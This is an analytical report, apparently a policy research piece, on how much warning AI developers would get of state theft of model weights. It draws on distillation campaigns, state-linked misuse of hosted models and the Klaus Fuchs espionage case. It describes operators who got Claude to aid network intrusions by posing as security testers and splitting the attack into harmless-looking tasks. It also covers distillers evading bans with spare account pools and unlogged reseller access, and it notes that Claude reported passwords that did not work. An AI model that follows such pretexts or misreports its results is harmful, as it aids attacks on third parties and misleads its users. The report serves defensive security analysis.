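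Disputes between AI companies and the government can hinder cooperation. Before the memorandum, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Trump ordered federal agencies to cut ties with the company, and the defence secretary designated it a "supply chain risk", according to MeriTalk's *White House Orders AI Push Across National Security Agencies*. Anthropic responded with two lawsuits. The memorandum lets agencies make exceptions of up to a year for companies whose contracts they would otherwise have to end, including for sharing threat intelligence. An agency could therefore keep warning a company during a dispute, though the company might be less willing to let the agency see its records in return.

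The government can also warn the whole industry publicly, as the NSA (the US signals intelligence agency), the FBI and CISA did in September 2026 when they accused six China-based companies of distillation, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). A public warning reaches every developer, including those without a government partnership, but it also reaches the people it accuses. Some warnings are very general, such as when intelligence chiefs from five allied countries told technology companies at Stanford in 2023 that authoritarian states were after their innovations. That was useful background, but it gave no company a reason to check a particular server at that time.

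One older channel for warnings closed when the Trump administration dismantled the Disruptive Technology Strike Force. The Justice and Commerce departments ran it jointly to combat technology theft and export violations, and it had brought criminal charges in 25 cases by the end of 2024. The White House points instead to a 42 percent rise in counterintelligence arrests in 2025. Neither figure measures how quickly a developer would learn of a threat.

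There are no published figures for how long it takes to act on a sign after someone notices it, and the cases vary widely. The State Department took a day to tell Microsoft about Storm-0558, while some telecommunications companies first learned about Salt Typhoon from a newspaper. In the OpenAI recorder case, nine days passed between the discovery and the arrest, including the time the company spent identifying a suspect.

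A channel that takes nine days to pass on a warning is fast enough for a report that a spy service has begun planning a theft, because that report might arrive months before any copying. If a thief can copy the weights within a day, the same channel is far too slow for a warning about unusual outgoing traffic. The developer has to be able to act on its own evidence when signs appear on the systems that hold the weights, and government intelligence is most useful if it has arrived by then.

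## How much warning have distillation and misuse of hosted models given so far?

Nobody has published a timeline of a state stealing a frontier model's weights, but AI companies have published several accounts of state-linked groups using their hosted models. These accounts are the only direct evidence of how fast AI developers notice such groups. Most of them don't include the date the activity began, so readers can't calculate how long detection took.

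### State hackers who used Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into other organisations' networks. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it named GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and got into a handful. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work.

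The operators told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences. They also split the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate. At the busiest times, Claude was handling several requests a second, and Anthropic wrote that the "sustained nature of the attack" eventually exposed the operators. The company spent the next ten days working out the extent of the campaign and banning accounts as it found them. It disclosed the case on 13 November, about two months after noticing it.

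Anthropic doesn't say when the group started, so outsiders can't calculate how long detection took. Detection clearly came too late for the organisations that the group had already entered. Claude often claimed to have found passwords that didn't work, and some of the other break-ins may have failed for that reason rather than because the group was detected.

The campaign also moved quickly. In Anthropic's examples, Claude needed one to four hours to find and use a way into a target, and two to six hours to extract data from a database. A developer that takes a day to confirm its suspicions could be too late to protect the organisation under attack, though it could still protect the next one.

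Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group that used Claude against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The group copied more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government authority and the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components. Anthropic's findings fit public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, the group that broke into Microsoft's email. Anthropic again gives no start date for the operation.

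Misuse lasted for weeks in two cases from the same report, though neither involved a state. A political activist ran a hacking campaign for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer's software. Criminals used another stolen key for about three weeks. A state could hide in the same way, because the activity appears in the developer's records under the key's rightful owner.

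### Distillation of Claude, Gemini and GPT models

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling Claude. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used proxy services, which resell access through large numbers of accounts.

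Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, but doesn't say how much warning this gave. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Google has reported a campaign that sent more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini models, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. Google blamed companies and researchers looking for a competitive edge.

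Anthropic attributed the first of these campaigns with published start and end dates to Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) describes a letter in which Anthropic said the campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June 2026. It produced more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts, or about 640,000 exchanges a day.

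Those dates may not cover the whole campaign. In September, Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, so at least 122 million were not in the earlier count. Either most of the distillation happened after 5 June, or Anthropic had missed much of it when it wrote the letter. Anthropic also reported that when it banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

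The September report named seven Chinese companies and gave totals for five of them, which add up to about 190 million exchanges. Most of these totals cover short periods. DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges took place over 14 days in July, but Anthropic doesn't say that DeepSeek started or stopped on those dates. DeepSeek's daily average over those 14 days was more than five times the total number of exchanges Anthropic had attributed to it in February. DeepSeek may have greatly expanded its campaign, or Anthropic may have become better at recognising it.

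The most useful dates come from OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which dates the earliest observed activity to the first week of July 2026. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* gives the date as 1 July. The operators wanted the hidden reasoning that the model produces before it answers, which is valuable for training another model. They began with a small number of requests. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI recorded 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 users, and by 28 July it had stopped the campaign. It later found similar activity from 15,000 users, according to Xakep, a Russian computer security magazine. OpenAI hasn't shown that the attempts succeeded.

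| Campaign | First activity | Detection | Disruption | Public disclosure | Scale | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, using Claude to hack | No date given | Mid-September 2025 | Over the next ten days | 13 November 2025 | About 30 targets, a handful entered | Anthropic blames a Chinese state-sponsored group but sets out no evidence |
| Russian group, using Claude to hack | No date given | No date given | Between December 2025 and August 2026 | September 2026 | More than 20 targets | Consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard |
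| Distillation of Gemini | No date given | No date given | No date given | About February 2026 | Over 100,000 requests | Google blames companies and researchers |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, distilling Claude | No date given | During the campaign for MiniMax | No date given | 23 February 2026 | Over 16 million exchanges, about 24,000 accounts | Anthropic claims high confidence |
| Alibaba, distilling Claude | 22 April 2026 | By 24 June 2026 | 5 June 2026 or later | 24 June 2026 | Over 28.8 million exchanges, almost 25,000 accounts | Anthropic names Alibaba |
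| Five Chinese companies, distilling Claude | No date given, but counts begin in March 2026 | No date given | By August 2026 | September 2026 | About 190 million exchanges | Anthropic claims high confidence |
| Operators distilling OpenAI's models | 1 July 2026 | By 28 July 2026 | 28 July 2026 | 30 September 2026 | 16,000 requests in two days | OpenAI links a "core cluster" to people associated with Moonshot |

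Only the Alibaba campaign and the one against OpenAI have a date for the first known request, and neither has a published date of detection. The companies must have noticed each campaign before they stopped it or complained about it, so, counting from the first known request, OpenAI took at most 27 days to detect the campaign against it, and Anthropic took at most 63 days to detect Alibaba's. Both limits are well below the four-month median detection time for espionage in Mandiant's investigations of network intrusions. However, two campaigns are too few to establish a typical detection time, and either may have begun before its first known request.

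A short lag can still be expensive. At Alibaba's average rate, each week's delay would have given it another 4.5 million answers.

### The joint advisory and China's reply

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, a warning about six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also called Zhipu). The warning dates the distillation to "at least late 2024". The agencies believe that the six companies extracted billions of tokens from American models and that distillation is the core of these companies' AI development.

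The agencies say DeepSeek began in late 2024 and Moonshot by mid-2025. They date Alibaba's and MiniMax's activity to late 2025 and StepFun's to between late 2025 and early 2026. They also say Z.AI had collected billions of tokens by mid-2026.

These dates are too imprecise to calculate a lag in weeks, and some can't be right. The agencies list the models that DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025", but the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. They also say DeepSeek used the listed models to train R1, but DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, before several of those models existed. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1, or combined evidence from different periods.

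The advisory came at least 20 months after the activity it describes began, but developers had earlier warnings. According to Anthropic, OpenAI had been calling attention to distillation since early 2025, so the first public complaints came within about six months of DeepSeek's reported start. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* notes that the White House made its own accusation in April 2026. The agencies' main contribution in September was to combine evidence about several developers and recommend what to look for.

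Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* summarises the agencies' indicators:

- An account that runs around the clock without the idle periods of a human user.
- An unusual ratio between what an account subscribes to and how much it uses the API.
- A new subscription that reaches its maximum usage almost at once.
- Groups of accounts that behave in a coordinated way.
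- Sudden changes in the data that identify an account.

Most of these signs would also appear when an honest company automates its work, and a campaign spread over several services may look ordinary on each. The agencies therefore recommend comparing records across developers, cloud hosts and resellers.

The agencies also suggest that developers quietly give suspected distillers worse answers or send them to a weaker model. This would make the data they collect less valuable without alerting them, but legitimate customers who were wrongly suspected could also get worse answers. The agencies report that the Chinese companies already check answer quality for signs of such countermeasures, so this approach may not work for long.

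The agencies say only that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker claim than that the government ordered or ran the campaigns. An intelligence service looking for a government order to distil a particular model might find nothing, because a company that wants to improve its products doesn't need such an order.

China rejected the accusations the next day. Its Ministry of Commerce said they lacked factual and legal grounds and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet. The ministry had made a similar argument during the summer about Kimi K3, a model Moonshot released on 16 July. It denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while calling distillation common in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, from CSET, a research centre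 at Georgetown University. Saying that distillation is common doesn't answer the American complaint, because Anthropic and the US agencies also call it a legitimate technique. They object to the false accounts and the copying of a competitor's model without permission.

The public evidence doesn't settle the dispute. Anthropic says it traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, which would be strong evidence if outsiders could examine it. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, points out that OpenAI "did not offer hard evidence" for the link it drew to Moonshot. OpenAI also couldn't establish that all the operators belonged to one group, according to Asianet Newsable.

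Kimi K3 shows how hard it is to check even a specific accusation. On 22 July, six days after its release, a senior White House official said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). The agencies repeated the claim in September, but Anthropic's account of Moonshot that month describes requests mainly to a different model family, Opus. Moonshot denies creating K3 by distillation. Anthropic and OpenAI have a commercial interest in stopping rivals from copying their models, and Anthropic also uses the campaigns to argue for export controls on chips. These interests are a reason to want independent confirmation, though they don't make the accusations false.

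### What gives a campaign away

Distillation usually requires a great many answers, which makes it easier to detect, but the requests from any single account can look normal. According to Anthropic, Moonshot sent almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 accounts in one ten-day period, an average of fewer than six requests per account per day. The OpenAI campaign averaged about four requests per user over its two busiest days. A per-account usage limit would not have caught either campaign unless a few accounts sent most of the requests.

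Anthropic says it recognises distillation by large numbers of similar requests concentrated on a few valuable abilities. A single request can be harmless. The pattern appears only when the developer links the accounts and compares what they ask for, so the lag depends partly on how fast similar requests accumulate:

*detection lag = number of linked requests needed to see the pattern ÷ number of such requests per day*

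Suppose a developer recognises a campaign after linking 10,000 requests. If the campaign sends 8,000 requests a day, roughly the rate on the busiest days at OpenAI, the developer would notice it after a day and a quarter. At 100 requests a day, the developer would need 100 days, and someone who needed only 200 answers would finish unnoticed.

The threshold is invented, but the example shows why going slowly helps someone misusing a model more than someone distilling it. The slow distiller still gets only 10,000 answers before the developer notices, a fifteenth of the 150,000 exchanges in the smallest campaign Anthropic described in February. This assumes the developer keeps its records for 100 days and can link the accounts. If the developer looks only at each day's traffic, the slow distiller could continue indefinitely.

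OpenAI stopped the campaign it faced three or four days after the surge. It had apparently not acted on three weeks of earlier low-volume activity. This fits the idea that volume triggers detection, but OpenAI may have caught the campaign partly because independent researchers had told it what to look for. According to Tom's Hardware, the researchers tested similar weaknesses in early July and reported them to the companies.

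In May 2026, an Anthropic classifier, a program that screens requests for dangerous content, blocked a request for help with a grant application for risky virus research at a military institute. The subject of the request revealed this small-scale use, without any unusual volume. Anthropic then discovered a platform that gave dozens of researchers hidden access to its models from countries where it doesn't offer them. It banned the accounts, but the operator regained access within days.

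In another case, someone at a state-associated laboratory used Claude to write an entire grant application in about an hour. The classifiers didn't block it, because the research had legitimate uses and aimed to weaken a virus. The user was one of more than a dozen customers sharing a reseller's account, so even the account's total traffic was little evidence about any one person.

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions of states it considers adversaries. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. So small-scale use by state institutions seems fairly common, and most of it may be harmless. A developer that monitored this use, instead of banning or ignoring all of it, would have a chance to learn what those institutions are working on and might catch the few projects that matter.

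The published cases probably make large campaigns look more typical than they are. Anthropic says it chose the "most notable and novel" activity it had found, so its report is unlikely to include a user who sent 200 careful requests and then stopped, even if Anthropic noticed.

### A rival's model and a state's attack

A company that distils Claude wants a better model to sell, so stopping it halfway through collecting Claude's outputs still limits the loss. The state hackers in Anthropic's cases wanted to get into particular organisations, and a few hours of Claude's help could be enough to do that.

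Banning accounts also affects distillers and hackers differently. When Anthropic banned distillers' accounts, other accounts replaced them within hours, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal. A distiller with thousands of spare accounts loses little from a ban, but losing access for a few hours could matter more to a hacking group in the middle of a break-in, since it gives the developer time to warn the victim. The Russian group might have coped well with an interruption, because its operation was largely automated and people needed to adjust it only occasionally.

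A state can still benefit from distillation later. The Jamestown Foundation reports on Chinese research into distillation for military use, and Anthropic argues that a distilled model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Warning time for the military use of such a model would need a separate estimate.

Distillation and misuse can also overlap in the same traffic. Moonshot was secretly passing its customers' requests to Claude when one customer, who Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, submitted surveillance data about a particular person. The customer apparently thought Moonshot's own model was analysing it. DeepSeek also passed on requests from someone working with data from a Russian defence agency. Anthropic discovered this state-linked activity by accident while investigating commercial distillation. A sensitive request in such traffic does not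 necessarily show that a state was deliberately using Claude.

### Why these lags don't apply to stolen weights

OpenAI detected the campaign on its service within 27 days because the operators had to keep sending requests to OpenAI. Every request left a record, so once OpenAI recognised the pattern, it could search those records and find about 11,000 more users. A developer has no record of requests sent to a stolen copy of its model.

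So a developer that discovered distillation within a month or two can't assume it would discover the use of a stolen model as quickly. Nor can it infer from those lags how soon it would notice the theft itself, because a team that is good at linking fraudulent customer accounts may have no special skill at spotting an intruder in the company's network.

Even on hosted models, developers can't always see what customers do. The biology platform sent some of its traffic through a service that kept no record of the content. After Anthropic banned the platform's accounts in May, the platform's users continued to reach Claude through partners that also kept no record. Anthropic could still screen requests as they arrived and ban accounts it recognised, which it couldn't do with a stolen copy.

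## How soon would a completed theft become visible?

In the invented campaign, the thieves finished copying the weights on day 310 and first used the model on day 400. A developer that noticed nothing before day 310 would have lost the weights for good, but someone might still discover the theft in time to prepare for what the state does with them.

No state theft of a frontier model has been confirmed, so the best-documented comparison is the Soviet theft of American atomic bomb designs. Historians know roughly when that spying began, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb, and when the West discovered both.

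### The Soviet bomb and Klaus Fuchs

Klaus Fuchs was a German-born physicist who worked on Britain's atomic bomb project and, from 1943, on the American one, the Manhattan Project. The dates of his spying come mainly from *Klaus Fuchs*, an account by MI5, the British security service.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late 1941 | Fuchs offers atomic secrets to the Soviet Union |
| February 1944 | A Soviet intelligence officer in New York sends a cable that later helps to identify him |
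| July 1948 | US analysts call mid-1953 the most probable date for a Soviet bomb |
| July 1949 | MI5 starts intercepting Fuchs's letters and telephone calls |
| 29 August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first bomb |
| 1 September 1949 | An American aircraft picks up radioactive traces |
| 23 September 1949 | President Truman announces the test |
| 24 January 1950 | Fuchs confesses |
| 1 March 1950 | A British court sentences him to 14 years in prison |

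The United States discovered the first Soviet nuclear test within weeks because it had prepared to detect one. Burr (2009), in *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*, describes a detection system that the US military began planning in 1947 and was running routinely by the spring of 1949. Its first 111 alerts had natural causes, such as earthquakes. The Soviet bomb triggered the 112th, and scientists needed about three weeks of further sampling and analysis to confirm it.

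Fuchs went undiscovered as a spy for more than seven years. After he returned to Britain in 1946 to work at its atomic research centre, MI5 reviewed his record, including his communist past, and found nothing incriminating.

The CIA's analysts had expected the Soviet bomb much later, in 1953. They thought a bomb by mid-1950 was only "remotely possible", according to Atomic Archive's text of *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*. They repeated the 1953 date five days before the test and again after it, three days before Truman's announcement.

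*How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces much of the error to estimates of the Soviet uranium supply. The analysts trusted pre-war geological surveys, which suggested that the Soviet Union had too little ore for a large programme. But a source at a chemical plant in Soviet-occupied Germany reported that it was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, about as much as the United States made in six to ten years. Calcium that pure had no use outside nuclear work, and this much could have helped produce 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The analysts decided that the ore figures must be right and the programme was going badly.

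Analysts of AI could make the same mistake with chips. If they're sure that a state has too few chips to train a frontier model, they may dismiss good evidence that it has one. They could also blame theft for a model that the state trained on chips they didn't know about.

The bomb test showed that the Soviet Union could build a bomb, but not how it had learned to. MI5 was intercepting Fuchs's letters before the test, because American codebreakers had read old Soviet cables. In July 1950, four months after Fuchs was sentenced, the CIA's analysts still believed that the Soviet Union had gained nothing from spying on the Manhattan Project. They were wrong, but historians still find it hard to tell how much time the spying saved, because the supply of uranium largely set the pace of the Soviet programme.

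### Evidence that the weights are gone

A developer might find **forensic traces** of a theft months later, perhaps while investigating something else. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that once investigators of the SolarWinds campaign knew what the malicious activity looked like, they started finding it everywhere. A warning from another victim could similarly show an AI company what to look for in its own records, if it still has them.

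The traces may not show what the intruders took. Nevo said investigators knew which networks the SolarWinds intruders had entered and that the intruders had sent out very large amounts of information, but did not know everything it contained. A developer might likewise find that several terabytes had left its network without knowing whether they were weights, customer data or an unrecorded backup.

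**A human source** could supply the missing explanation. The state needs people to run and adapt the stolen model, and one of them might talk to a foreign intelligence service. The state can delay this by telling very few people. In 1946 German physicists came back from job interviews in the Soviet Union and told Western intelligence about the atomic work there. Soviet security cracked down after five of them had turned up in the West. The physicists' reports and letters from colleagues who stayed showed where some of the work was happening, but gave no direct information about its progress.

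A source may also be mistaken, or lying for money. An engineer who says his company "has Claude" might mean stolen weights, a model distilled from Claude, or an ordinary account under a false name. An intelligence service would need to know which of these he had seen.

**Intercepted communications** can be more precise, but they may take years to read. In 1949, the FBI gave British counterintelligence deciphered messages that included a five-year-old cable from February 1944, reproduced by NOVA, the American television science programme. The cables used a codename for Fuchs, and investigators at one stage suspected both him and his colleague Rudolf Peierls, who was innocent.

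The British authorities couldn't use the cables in court without revealing that the Americans had broken Soviet codes. Five months of intercepting Fuchs's mail and calls had produced nothing incriminating, so they needed a confession. Theodore Hall, another Manhattan Project spy, never stood trial, although a cable from November 1944 gave his full name. A government that learned of a weight theft from a secret source might similarly keep quiet for years, leaving the developer without warning.

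### Signs of a stolen model in use

**A sudden jump in a rival's abilities** would be public if the rival released its model. But analysts can't call the jump unexplained unless they know how good the rival should have been, and in 2026 they disagreed about this. Mahmood told a US congressional committee in April that China's frontier AI was generally considered about seven months behind America's. In June the former White House AI adviser David Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months, while Stanford's AI Index suggested that Chinese models had largely closed the gap in quality, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). A model that arrived three months early would fall within the range of these estimates.

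A jump in capability can also come from better algorithms, more chips, or illicit distillation, which means training on another model's outputs without stealing its weights. Just Security recounts that in 2024 Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly connected with DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. Sacks said publicly that there was "substantial evidence" of distillation only after DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, which drew attention to evidence that already existed.

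Mahmood argued that people should increasingly view Chinese companies' successes in the context of a state-backed campaign to steal American technology. An analyst who sees every good Chinese model as a sign of theft cannot use a good model to tell whether a particular theft happened, though the general suspicion may be fair.

**Outputs that resemble the stolen model** would be better evidence. A developer can compare a suspect model's answers and mistakes with those of its own model. It could also train its model in advance to give an unusual reply to a secret phrase, then try the phrase on the suspect model. Both tests require access to the suspect model, which a state running it on private machines won't provide. Mistral's leaked model was easy to recognise because the leaker had posted it on a public website.

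Distillation can also make one model resemble another. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in April 2026 that foreign actors who extract American models this way can't replicate their full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). A match on almost all questions, including obscure ones nobody would bother to distil, would therefore be stronger evidence of stolen weights.

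A state could weaken this test by training a second model on the stolen copy's answers and releasing only the second one, which would look like an ordinary distilled model. The developer might notice that its records contained too few suspicious requests to explain the resemblance, but it might equally have failed to detect other such requests, as Anthropic may have done with much of Alibaba's traffic.

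**Attacks that show the model's skills** may be the only sign if the state keeps the model to itself. A victim might see intruders working faster than people can, or exploiting a weakness that only the best models could have found. The victim has to notice the attack first, and a state could delay the sign further by using the model only to prepare attacks and having human hackers carry out the visible steps.

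An attack doesn't reveal where the model behind it was running. For example, the Chinese group that attacked about 30 organisations in 2025 was using Claude through Anthropic's service. Investigators would have to rule out hosted models, models that anyone can download, the state's own unreleased models and highly skilled human hackers before inferring a theft. Hosted models are the easiest to rule out, though not with certainty, because developers can check their records for matching requests.

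### Why a state might hide the model, or show it

The strongest reason for a state to keep a theft secret is that it may want to steal the next model too. AI 2027 describes a fictional scenario in which Chinese leaders think their hackers can steal the American company's weights "perhaps only once", because the company will detect the theft and improve its security. They therefore have to decide whether to take the current model or wait for a better one. A state that could steal undetected wouldn't face this choice, and would have strong reason to keep the theft secret so that it could steal again.

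A state may also want to avoid retaliation. In the story, the American president responds to the theft with cyberattacks on the Chinese AI project. A real government might tighten export controls or repair the systems that the stolen model could help attack, which would reduce the model's value to the thief.

Stalin had a similar reason to hide his bomb. According to Burr, Soviet leaders didn't want to give the United States a reason to speed up its own weapons work, and they didn't know that it could detect a test. After Truman's announcement made the test public, the Soviet government tried to give the impression that it had possessed the bomb since 1947, without acknowledging the test.

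A few intelligence officers can use a stolen model in secret, but a state that wants an economic advantage has to give it to many companies or researchers, and each new user is another person who might talk. Of the purposes Nevo described, catching up economically is therefore more likely to reveal the theft than a single terrible act, which needs few users and might give no warning.

A state could also show the model's abilities and lie about where they came from. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, another fictional scenario, a Chinese company further trains a stolen American model and plans to release it as "Deep-1". This would bring prestige and customers, and foreign governments might be more cautious towards a country that seemed to have caught up on its own. But the original developer could test the released model. Publishing the weights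 would be riskier, because outsiders could examine them directly.

### AI 2027's one month

AI 2027's security supplement assumes that the US government would find out about China's theft "within a month", but cites no past case or data for this figure. Discovery is much faster in the story itself, where an AI system that monitors the company's traffic notices an unusual transfer early one morning, and the company's leaders tell the White House.

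One month is close to the 25 days between the Soviet bomb test and Truman's announcement, but this is weak support. An aircraft can collect debris from a nuclear explosion thousands of kilometres away, and running a stolen model releases nothing comparable. The 25 days is also the time it took to discover a weapon in use. Dean's assumption concerns the theft, and the comparable figure for that is the seven years or more it took to identify Fuchs.

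The Fuchs case may be too pessimistic a comparison. He passed on documents and knowledge over several years, which left no trace as large as a transfer of several terabytes. Computer intrusions are more like weight theft, but of the seven dated cases described earlier, only Storm-0558 had a measured lag of about a month. That lag doesn't cover the theft of the signing key.

The assumption is easier to defend for the theft in the story, where the thieves take the weights quickly and make little effort to stay hidden afterwards because they want to use the model at once. A developer that monitors its outgoing traffic well might discover such a theft the same day. The government would learn of it within a month if the company reported it promptly, which OpenAI did not do after its smaller breach in 2023. The historical cases do not support an assumption of one month for thieves who try to stay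 hidden.

In the invented campaign, the developer happens to discover the theft 30 days after the copying ends, which gives it 60 days' warning before the state first uses the model. If discovery took four months, it would come on about day 430, a month after first use.

### How ordinary progress could hide a theft

While a stolen model stays secret, other developers' models keep improving. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models at hacking, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

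The shorter figure comes from 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as finding a weakness in a program. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well on them as the best models released four months earlier. The longer figure comes from simulated company networks, where a model must carry out a long attack by itself. One of these attacks has 32 steps, and AISI estimated that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in it as a model released almost seven months earlier.

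These lags give a rough idea of how long a stolen model would keep a lead over what everyone can download:

*remaining lead = open-weight lag − time from the model's release to the thief's first use*

| Thief's first use | Remaining lead with a 4-month lag | Remaining lead with a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months before release | 6 months | 9 months |
| On release | 4 months | 7 months |
| 3 months after release | 1 month | 4 months |
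| 6 months after release | None | 1 month |

A state would therefore gain most from a model that its developer hasn't released yet. It would have much less reason to steal one that has been on sale for six months, especially since open-weight models can be cheaper to run. AISI estimated that a long run on its simulated networks cost about $85 with either of the two Claude models it compared, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

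Once open-weight models catch up with the stolen model, an attack that shows its skills is no longer evidence of a theft, because the attackers could have downloaded something equally good. A rival's jump in ability becomes ambiguous even sooner if the rival has unreleased models that are better than the open ones. If investigators need four months to work out how an unusual attack was possible, a free model may be capable of the same attack by then. Old network records, human sources and intercepted messages don't lose their value as open models improve, so they become relatively more important over time.

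The same progress limits how much defenders lose by missing a theft. AISI regards the lag as time for defenders to prepare before today's best hacking abilities become available without the same safeguards. They have to be ready by then even if nobody steals a model, and a theft brings that date forward by at most what remains of the lag.

AISI based its estimate of the lag only on hacking tests, and it warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from the result. It considers the simulated networks weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has fewer of them, and they lack the active defenders of a well-protected real network. It also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

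Another reason to be careful about calling this progress ordinary is that GLM-5.2 comes from Z.AI, one of the six companies that US agencies accuse of distillation. If this copying through customer accounts helped narrow the gap, better defences against it could widen the gap again, and a stolen model would keep its lead for longer.

The uncertainty is greatest for the models most worth stealing. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. AISI says it can't predict from its estimate whether open-weight models will match those jumps, so a stolen copy of either model might have kept its lead for well over seven months.

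## How are the pieces combined into an estimate, and how far off could it be?

Because the invented campaign in the earlier sections had fixed dates, it could yield only one warning time. Real thefts would vary a great deal, so a useful estimate shows how often a developer would get months of warning, days of warning or none.

A simple calculation can produce the estimate from two numbers for each stage: its mean length in months, *m*, and its detection rate, *d*. When *d* is small, it is roughly the chance that someone discovers the campaign in any one month of that stage.

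During each stage, the thieves need to finish before anyone discovers them. Suppose they are equally likely to finish in any week, however long the stage has already lasted, and that the same goes for discovery. The thieves then finish at a rate of 1/*m* a month, and their chance of finishing first is that rate divided by the two rates together:

*chance of passing unseen = (1/m) ÷ (1/m + d) = 1 ÷ (1 + d × m)*

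Stage lengths of this kind follow an exponential distribution, in which most stages are shorter than the mean and a few last much longer.

### A worked example

All the inputs below are invented. "Preparation" means everything before the thieves get into the developer's systems.

| Stage | Mean length | Detection rate | Chance of passing unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 6 months | 0.02 a month | 89 percent |
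| Access and spread | 4 months | 0.1 a month | 71 percent |
| Copying | 1 month | 0.5 a month | 67 percent |

Multiplying the three chances gives about 43 percent, so the thieves finish unseen in a little under half of all campaigns.

In the other campaigns, the warning depends on the stage at which someone discovers the thieves. When a stage's length is exponentially distributed, the average time left is the same however long the stage has already lasted. So if someone discovers the thieves during the preparation, an average of 6 + 4 + 1 = 11 months remain before the copying ends.

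| When someone discovers the campaign | Campaigns out of 1,000 | Mean warning |
|---|---|---|
| During preparation | 107 | 11 months |
| During access and spread | 255 | 5 months |
| During copying | 213 | 1 month |
| Not before the copying ends | 425 | None |

The mean warning across all 1,000 campaigns is about 2.7 months, but the median is only about 12 days. The chance of getting more than a month is about 42 percent. The mean is so much higher than the median because the campaigns discovered during preparation, about a tenth of them, account for 44 percent of all the warning time.

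A developer that planned around the mean warning of 2.7 months would be badly prepared, because a response that takes two months would come too late in about two-thirds of these campaigns. Leaving out the thefts that finish undetected raises the mean to 4.6 months, which is even more optimistic.

### Changing the inputs

Past intrusions offer a rough check on one of the invented numbers, the monthly detection rate *d*. If *d* is constant, half of all intrusions are discovered within 0.69/*d* months, so a rate of 0.1 implies a median lag of about seven months. Mandiant's median of 122 days for espionage implies a rate of about 0.17, and the 18-month median for the seven well-known cases implies about 0.04. Using 0.17 for access and spread would put the unseen share at 35 percent, while using 0.04 would put it at 52 percent. Both medians exclude intrusions that nobody discovered, so the true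 rate may be lower than either.

No similar record exists for the preparation or the copying, and all three rates could easily be wrong by a factor of three. The table shows how errors of that size and several other changes would affect the estimate.

| Case | Finishes unseen | Mean warning | Median warning | Chance of more than a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | 43 percent | 2.7 months | 12 days | 42 percent |
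| Detection rates three times as high | 13 percent | 5.1 months | 3 months | 70 percent |
| Detection rates a third as high | 73 percent | 1.1 months | None | 19 percent |
| Nobody can see the preparation | 48 percent | 1.7 months | 3 days | 35 percent |
| Copying takes 3 months | 26 percent | 4.3 months | 2.3 months | 63 percent |
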